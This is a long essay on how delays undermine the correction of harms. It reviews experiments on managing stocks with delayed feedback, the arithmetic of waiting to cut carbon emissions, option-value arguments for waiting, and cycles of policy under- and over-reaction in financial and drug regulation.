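Early experiments on delay gave mixed results. In *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks*, Diehl (1989) asked people to adjust a stock when their own actions also changed the disturbances affecting it. He varied the strength and the delay of this side effect. Stronger side effects worsened performance, but he could not show that the length of the delay mattered. Later work mostly suggests that it does, and Turner and colleagues conclude from their review of that work that longer delays tend to reduce performance. In *Illuminating the Logic of Stock Management Failure*, Strohhecker lists Diehl and Sterman's (1995) experiment in *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making* among those that again found people misjudging delays and feedback.

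The psychologist Berndt Brehmer used simulated forest fires to study similar problems. A fire chief who receives late reports may send crews to places where the fire has already passed. But Paich and Sterman (1992) pointed out in *Boom, bust, and failures to learn in experimental markets* that participants in such studies usually had little relevant training, and many other studies tested people only once. Their own experiment therefore gave people a familiar kind of task and several attempts at it.

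The study's 122 participants were students in an MIT management course, most of them with several years of business experience. Each student ran a company launching a new product and set its price and target capacity every quarter for ten simulated years. New capacity took a year to arrive on average. The only competitor was a computer-run company that followed simple rules.

The market contained both kinds of feedback loop. Recent buyers told others about the product, so sales produced more sales. But every sale removed a potential customer, so demand eventually fell to the level needed to replace worn-out units. Stronger word of mouth and a longer-lasting product made the boom sharper and the fall deeper. Paich and Sterman varied both factors to create five scenarios and assigned each student all five in one of several orders. Students had ten days, could take as long as they liked over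 each decision, and earned bonus points for profits.

One fairly typical student began with the hardest scenario. According to his log, he raised his capacity target to 500,000 units and vowed never to add more. He made the same vow at 1 million and again at 1.5 million. His target eventually reached 5 million units a quarter, although orders had peaked a year earlier at about 2.7 million. His cumulative losses reached $475 million, and he wrote "Fire the CEO" in the log.

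Paich and Sterman compared the students with a simple pricing and capacity rule with a target of half the market. It extrapolated the latest growth in sales, adjusted for unfilled orders, and added a fixed margin to costs. The rule did not account for the market running out of customers, but it earned more than the students in 87 percent of trials. In the hardest scenario, students lost $121 million on average while the rule made $229 million. In the easiest, they made $605 million and the rule made $922 million.

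Paich and Sterman call this benchmark naive, which is a little unfair to the students. The researchers set the strength of the rule's responses to the values that earned the most across the same five scenarios, so it reflected information that the students lacked.

The students did improve with practice, though not in the way one would hope:

| Measure | First trial | Fifth trial |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit, as a share of the rule's profit | 13% | 63% |
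| Students who beat the rule | under 4% | 17% |
| Initial goal for capacity, in units per quarter | about 300,000 | nearly 900,000 |
| Change in target capacity when demand is 1% higher | 0.49% | 0.32% |
| Change in target capacity when unfilled orders are 1% higher relative to capacity | 0.18% | 0.43% |

Much of the improvement seems to have come from learning roughly how large the market would be. Students began with a better guess and then paid less attention to actual demand. In the final trial, one student immediately raised capacity to about 2 million units and kept it there until quarter 30, even though orders passed 5 million. Paich and Sterman call this a "ballistic" strategy, because the student aims once and does not steer afterwards.

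This strategy worked reasonably well because the potential market was the same size in every scenario. It would work much less well for a company launching a different product. Average profit stopped rising after the fourth trial, and Paich and Sterman found no sign that practice helped students more in the scenarios with strong feedback, where they had most to learn. Scores varied so much that the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The students did learn to respond more to unfilled orders, so they weren't ignoring feedback entirely. Still, most had learned more about the particular market than about how to handle a boom.

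### Twenty games instead of one

The best evidence that people can learn comes from Fu and Gonzalez, in *Learning in Dynamic Decision Making*. They objected to the view that people lack the mental capacity to manage systems with delayed feedback, and gave 20 people far more practice than usual. Each person played the distributor in 20 beer games of 52 weeks each, making 1,040 ordering decisions in all. A computer played the other positions and passed on orders without amplifying them.

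A second group of 20 played the same games with a simpler screen. It showed only the orders they received, their own stock or backlog, the beer on its way to them, and what customers were ordering from the retailer. Average costs fell sharply in both groups:

| Information on the screen | Game 1 | Game 11 | Game 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All positions in the chain | $372 | $153 | $91 |
| Only the relevant figures | $218 | $157 | $86 |

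The simpler screen helped mainly at the beginning, and by about the tenth game the groups were performing at roughly the same level. Fu and Gonzalez report two different test statistics for the same comparison of costs in the first group, so their statistics warrant some caution. But costs fell by three-quarters in that group and by more than half in the other, and chance is unlikely to explain both drops.

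Half the players in the first group also thought aloud during three of the games. On average, they mentioned the supply line 2.1 times in the first game and 6.6 times in the last. Remarks about planning ahead rose from 0.5 to 7, while remarks about their own stock or backlog fell from 16.9 to 5.3. They seem to have learned to take account of what was already on the way, which most players in earlier experiments failed to do.

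Some of the improvement may have come from remembering the pattern of customer orders, which always rose from four cases to eight, returned to four, dropped to two, and then returned to four. The timing of these changes varied by no more than two weeks in either direction. A player who says that demand will soon rise may therefore understand the supply chain, or may only remember the rise from ten earlier games. A final game with an unfamiliar demand pattern would have helped to distinguish the two. Memory of customer demand is a less convincing explanation for players' greater attention to the supply line.

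Differences in design help reconcile the two experiments. Paich and Sterman gave participants five attempts at a market with strong reinforcing loops, whose strength changed between attempts. Fu and Gonzalez gave participants twenty attempts at a system that stayed nearly the same, with predictable partners. Their results refute the claim that people cannot learn to control a delayed system. They also show how much practice learning can take, even when every outcome is accurately reported and arrives within a short game.

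Fu and Gonzalez mention air traffic controllers as people who manage complex dynamic systems well. This is a fair example, but controllers handle many aircraft a day and quickly learn whether an instruction worked, while a fisheries minister may see only one stock collapse in a career.

### Whether experience and understanding help

*Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons* (Moxnes, 1998) reports an experiment with 83 people, mostly from Norway's fisheries sector. Each participant managed a simulated fish stock that nobody had fished before. Moxnes gave each of them exclusive rights to their stock to rule out the usual explanation for overfishing, which is that fishers who share a stock have little reason to leave fish for their rivals.

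Participants still built fleets that were 60 percent too large on average, and reduced the fish stock to 15 percent below its best level. Strohhecker reports that 74 percent of them over-invested. Moxnes thought misperception of feedback was the likely explanation. Rivalry may well make real overfishing worse, but people evidently build too many boats even without it. Experience in the industry was not enough to prevent the mistake, although experienced people might have done better than beginners.

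Turner and colleagues compared managers with students directly, using ten years of beer games from two American agricultural programmes. One mainly taught farm, ranch and conservation professionals, with an average age of 46, and the other mainly taught undergraduates, with an average age of 24. After removing teams with large errors in their records, they had 38 teams from the professionals' programme and six from the students'.

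The professionals' teams spent $4,988 on average and the students' teams $3,623. This difference could easily be due to chance, since there were so few student teams. The evidence was clearer that the two groups ordered differently after their stocks had recovered. Customers were buying eight cases a week, but factory players in the professionals' teams went on ordering 13.8 on average, compared with 5.2 in the students' teams. The professionals' stocks therefore kept growing.

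Turner and colleagues suggest that the older players kept placing large orders because these had got them out of backlog. They may also have wanted spare stock in case demand rose again, a sensible precaution in farming. The comparison cannot separate the effects of experience and age. But the first explanation fits *Delays Impair Learning*, in which managers were more confident in their prior beliefs than other participants and did worse when the task did not match those beliefs. Experience seems to help mainly when a problem resembles earlier ones.

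Strohhecker tested whether people who understand how stocks build up are better at controlling a system, by giving 79 German business students five puzzles about stocks and flows and one attempt at running a simulated pump factory. New production took three weeks, and the aim was to keep total costs low over 26 weeks. Of the 72 usable attempts, only 39 beat the simple policy of producing whatever customers had just ordered.

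Students who did better on the puzzles tended to have lower costs, but the correlation was only about −0.31, so puzzle scores accounted for about 10 percent of the variation in costs. Once Strohhecker controlled for intelligence and economic knowledge, the remaining relationship was weak and could have been due to chance. Understanding accumulation may still help, because it overlaps with intelligence and the final analysis included only 63 students, but the result suggests that someone can know the bathtub rule and still run a factory badly. *The effects of feedback format on dynamic decision making* reported a similar result in 2002. Participants' explanations of their decisions showed that they knew what made a task complex but could not cope with it effectively.

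### Learning from a single case

The players who improved most did so by running the same system repeatedly. A society can't practice this way on a harm that happens only once. Governments make many decisions during the harm and can adjust as they go, but so can beer game players during a single game, and most of them do badly. Paich and Sterman acknowledge good arguments that real life is more like the first trial of an experiment than the last.

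An institution can learn across cases even if each case outlasts a career, as long as it keeps records and its staff use them. It can also run many cases at once. Suppose a health service wants to compare the two methods that succeed 60 and 50 percent of the time, and each result takes five years. If it starts 400 patients on each method together, it will have an answer in five years. A doctor who treated the same 800 patients one at a time, waiting for each result before starting the next, would need 4,000 years.

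Learning by comparison is mostly impossible when a harm affects everyone at once, because no unaffected group remains. If countries adopt a technology at different times, the later ones can learn from the earlier ones, although there may be few of them and they will differ in other ways. They also learn very little from countries that adopted it ten years earlier if the disease takes forty years to appear. Institutions can still apply lessons from earlier harms about how to investigate. For example, a regulator who knows the history of asbestos should not be reassured by healthy old workers in another dusty trade, but could not use that lesson to decide how strict the new dust limit should be.

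Simulators can compress decades into an afternoon, so people can practise before the harm occurs. Fu and Gonzalez's players learned from a simulator, which is encouraging. But for a new harm, somebody has to guess which delays and feedback loops to include. If the guess is wrong, people may learn to control a system that behaves differently from the real one. Practising on several versions with different delays might reduce this risk, although Paich and Sterman's students faced five versions of a market and showed no sign of improving on the hardest ones. A simulator may therefore be more useful for teaching people to count corrections already under way than for teaching them how large a correction should be.

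## When waiting for more evidence is a mistake

A society that gets only one attempt at correcting a harm has good reason to want reliable evidence first. *Wait-and-see* means putting off action until there is more evidence of harm, and the usual argument for it has three premises:

Premise 1: Evidence about the harm will improve.

Premise 2: Early action is costly, and it buys nothing if the harm turns out to be minor.

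Premise 3: Later action can still work.

Conclusion: People should wait, and act only if the evidence shows that the harm is serious.

People routinely wait for more evidence before acting, and they are often right to. Sterman (2011), in *Communicating Climate Change Risks in a Skeptical World*, gives the example of boiling water for tea. Nobody needs to predict when the water will boil, because the kettle whistles as soon as it does, and taking it off the flame works at once. He argues that waiting would also be prudent for climate change if the delays were short at every step, from noticing the damage to passing laws, cutting emissions and changing the amount of greenhouse gas in the air.

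The first two premises are often true of slow harms, although a faint trend can take twenty years to stand out from noise. The third is usually false. If it were true, the only harm from waiting would be the damage done in the meantime.

### What a delay adds to a stock

Whether later action works depends on how fast the stock drains. Smog clears within days, so a city that waits ten years to clean up its traffic suffers ten more years of smog, but then has air as clean as if it had acted at once. If a stock drains slowly, most of what people add during the wait is still there when they act. A stock that refills slowly, such as skill in a workforce, has the reverse problem, because what is lost during the wait takes a long time to rebuild.

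Let r be the excess inflow, meaning the amount by which the inflow exceeds the outflow each year. Suppose it continues for τ years while people wait, and they then phase it out evenly over T years. The stock grows by rτ during the wait. During the phase-out the excess falls in a straight line from r to zero, so it averages r/2 and adds another rT/2. Altogether,

growth of the stock = r(τ + T/2)

At the end of this the stock stops growing but does not yet fall.

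For carbon dioxide, for example, the stock to watch is the total that people have ever emitted, minus any they have removed, because warming rises roughly in proportion to it. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, put the best estimate at 0.45°C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes. Because this total has no natural drain, the excess inflow is each year's net emissions. Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects 43.3 billion tonnes for 2026, with 38.2 billion from fossil fuels and cement and the rest from changes in land use such as deforestation.

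If the phase-out takes 30 years, the formula gives these results:

| Wait before the phase-out starts | CO2 added (billion tonnes) | Further warming | Length of phase-out that would make up for the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 650 | 0.29°C | 30 years |
| 5 years | 870 | 0.39°C | 20 years |
| 10 years | 1,080 | 0.49°C | 10 years |
| 15 years | 1,300 | 0.58°C | none, emissions would have to stop at once |

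A ten-year wait therefore adds about 0.2°C, or between 0.12 and 0.27°C across the IPCC's likely range. This assumes that emissions stay level during the wait. They have been roughly level recently, growing by 0.3 percent a year over the past decade, down from 1.7 percent in the decade before.

The last column shows that waiting for better technology lowers total carbon dioxide emissions only if each year of delay shortens the phase-out by more than two years. This could happen early on, when clean alternatives barely exist, but it can't continue for long because the phase-out would soon be down to zero years.

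A stricter target leaves less time to wait. Global Carbon Budget estimates that people can emit another 150 billion tonnes before warming reaches 1.5°C. If emissions fell by the same amount each year starting today, they would have to reach zero within seven years. If the cuts started next year, they would have to be finished within five years of starting. After about three and a half years of waiting, the whole 150 billion tonnes would be used up. It would also be hard to remove the excess carbon dioxide later. In a year, newer removal methods, which don't include planting trees, currently offset less than 30 minutes of fossil emissions.

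### Whether warming continues after emissions stop

Opponents of waiting often overstate the physical lag by claiming that decades of further warming will happen whatever anyone does. That would be true if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air stayed at its present level, because the oceans warm slowly. But if net emissions fell to zero, the oceans and plants would continue to absorb carbon dioxide, and the resulting fall in the amount in the air would roughly cancel the delayed warming.

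MacDougall and colleagues (2020) compared simulations from 18 climate models in which carbon dioxide emissions suddenly stop. Fifty years later, the average change in temperature was −0.07°C, and individual models ranged from −0.36 to +0.29°C. On average, then, warming roughly stops. Other gases and air pollution also affect the temperature, and sea level would keep rising for centuries.

Late action is more effective than many people fear, because every tonne not emitted reduces the eventual warming, and the benefit doesn't take generations to arrive. But once the temperature peaks, it stays near that level for a very long time. The third premise is therefore only partly true, since later action can stop the harm from growing but can't undo the warming caused by the wait.

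It also means that much of the lag comes from energy systems and politics. In the formula, τ is the time people take to decide, and T is the time they take to replace power stations, vehicles and factories.

Clean energy is slowing the growth in emissions, but not yet fast enough to produce a lasting decline. Researchers expect fossil emissions to fall by 0.4 percent in 2026, the first annual drop since 2020 according to Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables* (2026). This is mainly because oil use fell after the Iran conflict closed the Strait of Hormuz. The growth in solar power, wind power and electric vehicles offsets about two-thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise cause, according to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026).

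The drop in emissions may not happen, or may not last. The projection ranges from a fall of 1.5 percent to a rise of 0.6 percent. Gulf News also reports a warning from the climate scientist Corinne Le Quéré that emissions will probably rebound when the oil shortage ends, as they did after Covid and the global financial crisis.

Total emissions are still on course for a record because fires and forest damage in south-east Asia have increased emissions from land use. Atmospheric carbon dioxide will reach about 427.7 parts per million, 54 percent above its pre-industrial level. Someone who reads only that fossil emissions are falling could easily conclude that the problem is shrinking, which would be a stock-flow failure.

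### Whether people wait because they misread the stock

Sterman has argued since the 2000s that this mistake helps explain why people support delay. In 2008 he cited a survey in which 54 percent of Americans favoured waiting or going slowly on cutting emissions, with larger majorities in Russia, China and India. This preference seemed to need explaining because many of the same people said they supported action on climate change.

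His evidence came from an experiment that he and Linda Booth Sweeney published in 2007. They gave 212 graduate students at MIT a description of how emissions affect the climate, taken from an IPCC summary for non-specialists, and a graph in which the carbon dioxide in the air rises gradually and levels off by 2100. The students first estimated how much carbon dioxide the oceans and plants would remove each year, then drew the emissions that would produce the graph. In a correct drawing, emissions fall until they equal removal.

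Sterman reports that 84 percent of the students he tested drew graphs that violate conservation of matter, since carbon dioxide that enters the air and does not leave must still be there. Sixty-three percent thought the amount in the air could stabilise even if emissions levelled off above the rate of removal. Three-fifths of the students had degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, so a lack of technical education doesn't explain the result.

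Cutting emissions to match natural removal, the right answer to this puzzle, would not be enough to stop warming. The amount of carbon dioxide in the air would stay constant, but the temperature would keep rising as the oceans slowly warmed. The students who thought emissions only had to level off were therefore even further from what policymakers need to know, which is how far emissions must fall to stop warming.

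Sterman and Booth Sweeney suggested that low support for climate policy may come from misunderstandings like these, rather than from uncertainty or from caring little about the future. This is plausible, since people who believe that levelling off emissions would quickly stabilize the climate would think it safe to wait for serious damage before acting. But that doesn't establish that these misunderstandings cause the low support.

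In *Knowing how and knowing when*, Sterner, Adawi and colleagues (2019) set out to test the link, which they noted earlier stock-flow research on climate had not explicitly done. They gave a multiple-choice version of the puzzle to 214 people taking an open online course on sustainability. Only 21 percent chose the right graph, yet 93 percent of the 167 who also answered a question about policy wanted society to take strong action at once. So more than a hundred people must have wanted strong action though they could not solve the puzzle.

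So people can support climate policy without understanding how carbon dioxide accumulates. Understanding might still have some effect, but this sample couldn't reveal it because almost nobody in it favoured waiting. The participants were also hardly typical, since they had signed up for a course on sustainability.

Some wrong answers would tend to make people more worried. When participants explained their reasoning, 7.5 percent said that emissions had to fall below removal to make up for past emissions. Anyone who believes this will overestimate how hard it is to stabilise the amount in the air. Whether misunderstanding is linked to complacency therefore depends on which mistake people make.

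The experiment also shows how hard the mistake is to correct. After the first attempt, Sterner and colleagues asked some participants directly how emissions and removal would have to compare for the amount in the air to stabilise, and 54 percent answered correctly. Others answered the same question about a bath, and 70 percent were right. A third group read an explanation that compared the atmosphere to a bath. But when everyone tried the original puzzle again, only 28 percent solved it, up from 21 percent, and the difference could easily be due to chance. This fits the earlier evidence that many people know the bathtub rule but don't think to use it.

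Australian researchers had somewhat more success in 2013. Students who worked through a comparison between the atmosphere and a bathtub did better on a stabilisation task when the emissions figures were presented as text, but not when they were presented as a graph. These students also had a stronger preference for action. The results support Sterman's idea, but the image of a bath about to overflow may also make climate change seem more urgent without improving their understanding of accumulation.

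### Other reasons people wait

People may also prefer to wait because of how they weigh risk and time. Dutt and Gonzalez, in *Climate Risk Communication*, tested this with choices that required no knowledge of stocks. Participants started with $5 and could either pay a carbon tax of $6 immediately or wait and risk a tax of $18 or $36, due in 10 or 60 years with a probability of 20 or 80 percent. While they waited, their $5 earned 2 percent interest a year.

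The 43 participants who read a description of these terms waited more often when the later tax was small, distant or unlikely. Another 44 had to discover the terms by pressing unlabelled buttons, with each year lasting one second. They also waited more often when the tax was unlikely, by a wider margin than the first group, but its size and timing had no clear effect on them. Personal experience may therefore be a poor way to learn how bad a distant harm would be.

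Waiting left participants with more money on average in four of the eight problems in this experiment. In one, they faced a 20 percent chance of an $18 tax in ten years. If they waited, their $5 grew to $6.09 and the expected tax was $3.60, which left $2.49 on average. Paying immediately left them $1 in debt. People who fully understand a risk can therefore still prefer to wait without necessarily making a mistake.

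Surveys about actual policies suggest other reasons why people oppose them. For *Fighting Climate Change*, Dechezleprêtre, Fabre and colleagues (2024) surveyed 40,000 people in 20 countries. Support for a policy depended partly on people's beliefs about whether it would reduce emissions and how it would affect low-income households. Someone who understands accumulation can still oppose a fuel tax because they think it hurts the poor.

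Better information can change people's views, but not always for long. In *Increasing the acceptability of carbon taxation*, Fang and Innocenti (2024) tested videos in an experiment with 2,688 Americans. Some videos explained a carbon tax that returns the money equally to everyone, and some corrected mistaken beliefs about what other people think and do about the climate. The videos increased support for the tax at first, but the effect faded after several months. They weren't about stocks and flows, so the effect of a lesson on accumulation might last longer, but there is no obvious reason to expect that.

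Sterman's proposed link therefore remains plausible but poorly supported. Misreading the stock may make waiting seem safer to some people, but cost, fairness and doubts about policy probably matter too. Teaching people how stocks and flows work is worthwhile for its own sake but seems unlikely to change climate politics much.

### The best case for waiting

The strongest defence of waiting comes from investment theory. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck considered firms deciding whether to spend money they can't get back. A firm that invests today gives up the chance to learn more first. That chance has a value, called an *option value*, so the firm may do better to wait even when the investment looks profitable.

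Suppose a town can fit a filter to a factory at an unrecoverable cost of $100,000. The factory's discharge has an even chance of being harmful, and a study will show in a year whether it is. If the discharge is harmful and the town never acts, the damage will be $300,000, including $30,000 from the first year's discharge. Never fitting the filter therefore costs $150,000 on average, which is more than the filter costs, so a simple comparison favours fitting it now.

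But in this case the town does better to wait for the study. It then has a 50% chance of suffering $30,000 of damage before buying the filter, and a 50% chance of paying nothing. The expected cost is $65,000, which is $35,000 less than the cost of acting now.

In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher used similar reasoning to argue for protecting the environment. If people build on wild land and later discover that it was valuable, they can't restore it. So if they expect to learn more about its value, they have a reason to leave it alone, even if building looks slightly better on present evidence. Claude Henry made the same point independently that year and called it the *irreversibility effect*.

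This effect occurs in the town example if the discharge settles in a lake and stays there. Suppose the first year's discharge causes $150,000 of the damage instead of $30,000, because it keeps harming the lake after the factory stops discharging. The average cost of waiting rises to $125,000, so the town should fit the filter at once.

Both arguments fit into one condition. Let p be the probability that the harm is real, W the damage caused by the wait, and S the part of the cost that the town can't recover if the filter proves unnecessary. If the study settles the question and interest is negligible, acting now is better when

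pW > (1 − p)S

The left side is the expected loss from waiting when the harm is real, and the right side is the expected loss from acting when it isn't. Sunk costs increase S, which favours waiting, while irreversible damage increases W, which favours acting. With even odds and a $100,000 filter, the town should act if waiting would cause more than $100,000 of damage.

The study also has to finish in a reasonable time. If it takes ten years, W includes the damage from ten years of discharge. The study is worth even less if it might be inconclusive. Studies of slow harms often have both problems.

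### What economists found for climate

Climate policy involves both kinds of irreversibility, since a government can't recover the cost of a wind farm and can't easily remove carbon dioxide from the air. Charles Kolstad compared the two in models published in 1996 and found that sunk investment tended to matter more, so the prospect of learning favoured somewhat smaller emissions cuts at first. Alistair Ulph and David Ulph (1997) likewise found that the irreversibility effect need not hold for global warming.

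People can usually make up for emitting too much now by emitting less later. So in Kolstad's analysis, the permanence of emissions changes today's decision only if bad news could make people want to remove more carbon dioxide than they emit. If they would only want deeper cuts, they could still make them.

This result is easy to misuse. Kolstad asked whether the prospect of better evidence should make today's cuts larger or smaller than they would otherwise be. Even if the answer is smaller, substantial cuts may still be right today. The result is a much stronger argument against doing everything at once than for doing nothing.

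The condition also looks more relevant now than it did in 1996. Less than four years of emissions are left before 1.5°C, so anyone who wants to stay below that level may soon want to remove more carbon dioxide than people emit, and the technology to do so barely exists. People who accept a higher temperature have more room to adjust, so Kolstad's result may still apply to them, depending on how bad the damage might turn out to be.

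Sunk costs don't always favour waiting either. A coal-fired power station is also an expensive investment that its owner will want to run for decades. If firms keep building them while a government waits for evidence, the government ends up with fewer options than it started with. The option argument is therefore a reason to hesitate before building anything long-lived, whether a wind farm or a coal plant, but a poor reason to delay measures that cost little to reverse. Kolstad's own results suggested that a temporary carbon tax might be better than a permanent one because it leaves more flexibility.

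Finally, some evidence arrives only if somebody acts. Solar panels became much cheaper partly because manufacturers learned from making large numbers of them, which they did partly because governments subsidised the early buyers. A small country could have saved money by waiting for others to pay for these subsidies. If every country had waited, solar panels would probably still be expensive.

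## Regulation that comes late and then overshoots

A government that has delayed acting on a harm may then overreact, often in the months after a disaster. The political scientist Moshe Maor, in *Policy persistence, risk estimation and policy underreaction* (2014), defines *policy underreaction* as a response to a growing risk or opportunity that is systematically too slow or too weak, or that never comes. His *Strategic Policy Overreaction as a Risky Policy Investment* defines *policy overreaction* as a policy that imposes real or perceived costs on society without offsetting benefits.

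Both definitions need a benchmark, which could be the best response to the harm as it turned out or the best response to the evidence available at the time. Suppose a new strain of flu has a one in ten chance of being severe. A severe outbreak would do $20 billion of damage. A vaccine would prevent that damage and cost $1 billion, but the government has to order the vaccine before anyone knows how bad the strain is. Without the vaccine, the average loss is $2 billion, so the government should order it. Nine times out of ten the flu will be mild, and by the first benchmark the government will seem to have wasted $1 billion.

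The response to swine flu in 2009 was similar, and Meyer (2016) classes it as an overreaction in *Over- and under-reaction to transboundary threats*. The World Health Organization predicted the spread of the virus correctly but was too slow to recognise and announce that it was no more lethal than ordinary flu. Meyer counts a mistake as a failure only if officials could have avoided it with the knowledge and means they had. He warns that hindsight bias leads people to overestimate what anyone could have known beforehand. For example, writers have described plentiful early warnings of the Rwandan genocide, but many of these turned out to be vague or not very credible. Meyer also says that nobody knows whether governments underreact or overreact more often.

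Some disproportionate policies are deliberate rather than mistaken. Maor (2019), in *Deliberate disproportionate policy response*, argues that leaders sometimes overreact on purpose to please voters, or underreact to avoid blame, and that a deliberate underreaction can lead to a deliberate overreaction later. Daugbjerg and McConnell (2021), in *Rethinking disproportionate policy making by introducing proportionate politics*, also want analysts to take more account of politics. A ban that does little for public health may still solve a political problem for a minister, in which case better evidence about the harm won't change the minister's mind.

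### Public attention

In *Up and down with ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs argued that the American public rarely concentrates on one domestic problem for long, even if the problem remains unsolved. He called this the *issue-attention cycle* and divided it into five stages. In the first, some experts are worried about the problem, but the public takes little interest. A dramatic event then causes alarm, along with confidence that the government can solve the problem quickly. In the third stage, people learn that a solution would be expensive and would require sacrifices from many of them. In the fourth, they become discouraged or bored, and another issue takes over. In the last stage, the problem gets only occasional attention, although the agencies and programmes created when attention was highest usually survive.

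Downs thought conditions were usually much worse before the public became interested in them than afterwards. If so, public attention is a poor measure of harm. How strongly the correcting loop responds to a given level of harm rises and falls with the news, while the harm itself may hardly change.

Not every problem goes through the cycle. Downs lists three traits that make a problem likely to do so, as quoted in *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), a blog post that reprints much of his article. A minority suffers much more from the problem than most people do, the arrangements that cause it benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and the problem is not exciting, or no longer is. Asbestos disease had all three traits for most of its history.

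Reorganisations of the American federal government offer some evidence for the cycle. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) found that organisational activity on an issue peaks when public concern does, or just afterwards. But people may go on caring about a problem after they stop naming it as urgent. Resources for the Future, an environmental research institute, reviewed ten years of polls and found that support for environmental protection lasted even though pollution had largely disappeared from people's lists of the biggest problems. Downs seems to have been right about which problems people think of first, but if asked, they may support action on others too.

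### Ignored signals and sudden change

The political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner argue that government has limited attention. Officials receive far more information than they can act on, so they ignore most of it. Neglected problems get worse until one becomes urgent, and then policy changes abruptly. The result is *punctuated* policy change, meaning long quiet periods with occasional sudden jumps.

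Suppose a hospital's budget needs to grow by $2 million every year. A ministry that responds to each need raises the budget by $2 million a year, while one that ignores any gap below $10 million changes nothing for four years and then adds $10 million in the fifth. After several decades, the second ministry's record of annual changes consists of many zeros and a few large increases, with no small ones.

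Real budgets look somewhat like this. *Explaining Punctuations* plots changes in American federal spending from 1947 to 2009, category by category. It shows more tiny and enormous changes, and fewer middling ones, than the rough bell curve that would result if spending responded to many small, independent pieces of news. *A general empirical law of public budgets* found mostly small changes with occasional large ones in many Western democracies, both parliamentary and presidential. It described the pattern with a power function, a curve on which extreme changes are much more common than on a bell curve. Jones later co-wrote a warning about how researchers identify such curves, summarised in PoliSciData's *Why Log-Log Plots Mislead*. The excess of very large changes matters more here than the exact curve.

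Maor and Tosun, in *The Politics of Non-Proportionate Policy Response*, say the theory suggests that governments will swing between underreaction and overreaction. The budget figures are good evidence that policy changes abruptly, but they don't establish this swing alone. The second ministry in the example acts late and abruptly, but it never gives the hospital more than it needs. Needs can also jump, as when a war begins, and then even a perfectly proportionate government would make a few enormous changes. Showing that a particular jump was an overreaction requires a separate estimate of how much was necessary.

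### Financial rules after a crash

American financial regulation tends to tighten after a crash and loosen later. The law professor John Coffee calls this the *regulatory sine curve*. In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, he notes that commentators have traced the link between crashes and securities reform back to the South Sea Bubble, a British stock market crash of 1720.

*The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), a summary on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes a cycle that begins when a politician gets a reform through the legislature. Regulators then implement it with less and less conviction and enforce it weakly, and legislators eventually cut it back. Coffee found this pattern after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed accounting scandals, and again after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which followed the financial crisis. By 2012, Dodd-Frank's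 rules on executive pay were already much looser. Coffee (2018) wrote that almost all American changes since 2012 had been deregulatory.

Interest groups drive most of this cycle. Banks care about the rules every year, while most of the public cares only after a crash. Even groups that normally speak for investors may side with the banks, because measures that make the financial system safer can also reduce lending and employment. Coffee did not find the same cycle in Europe, so crashes evidently don't always lead to it.

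Romano, in *Dodd-Frank's Regulatory Morass*, gives a different account, in which the law was costly to implement because of its political origins. Loosening the law corrects an overreaction if politics produced a bad law, but it is the next underreaction if Coffee is right. Romano and Coffee disagree about what the rules should have been, and knowing that the rules were tightened and later loosened can't settle that.

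These swings have different causes. In a delayed correcting loop, policy overshoots even if everyone stays attentive, because people keep adding corrections before the earlier ones take effect. Downs's cycle needs no such delay, since voters could see every result immediately and still get bored. In Jones and Baumgartner's account, limited attention causes the delay, because officials do nothing until the problem is large. Interest groups cause most of Coffee's cycle, though delay helps them. If the public watches for two years and the rules take four years to write, lobbyists face little public scrutiny in the last two. Counting the corrections already under way would reduce the first kind of overshoot but would not stop a lobby from weakening a rule. Friedman's condition applies in every case, since a badly timed policy can make things worse regardless of why it is badly timed.

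### Thalidomide and the drug lag

American drug regulation went through this full cycle. In 1959, Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings at which critics accused drug companies of selling minor variants of existing drugs at high prices with exaggerated claims. At the time, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could block a new drug within 180 days if the company had not shown the drug was safe, but companies didn't have to prove their drugs worked. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) doubts that Congress would have changed this without thalidomide.

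In 1961 and 1962, reports emerged that European mothers who had taken thalidomide were giving birth to deformed babies. The FDA had kept the drug off the American market under the existing law, but some American doctors had received it for experimental use. Congress responded with the 1962 drug amendments, which required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, removed the FDA's deadline for deciding on new drugs, and gave the agency control over how companies tested drugs on people.

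Much of this law addressed a different problem from thalidomide. An article from the Cato Institute (2024), a think tank that generally opposes regulation, quotes two drug researchers who believe the amendments would not have kept thalidomide off the market. But the control over testing was relevant, because the drug had reached American doctors for experimental use.

The flow of new drugs fell sharply after the law, as Peltzman's figures show:

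| Average per year | 1951–54 | 1955–58 | 1959–62 | 1963–66 | 1967–70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chemical compounds | 39.0 | 42.0 | 43.5 | 17.0 | 15.3 |
| Other new drugs | 303.0 | 351.5 | 239.3 | 120.0 | 68.8 |

The other new drugs were mostly new combinations of existing compounds and copies under new brand names. Introductions of these drugs fell by 68 percent from 1951–62 to 1963–70, while introductions of new compounds fell by 61 percent. The law therefore coincided with a slightly larger fall in the products Kefauver's witnesses had complained about, but it was hardly selective.

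The economist Sam Peltzman estimated how many new compounds would have appeared without the 1962 amendments. He assumed that companies want a certain number of compounds on the market, which depends on how many prescriptions people buy and how much they spend on doctors. Each year the companies close part of the gap between that number and the number already available, as in Sterman's rule for managing a stock. Using data from 1948 to 1962, Peltzman estimated that they closed about two-thirds of the gap each year. From this he predicted an average of 41 new compounds a year after 1962. The actual average was lower by 25 a year, and he attributed the entire shortfall to the amendments.

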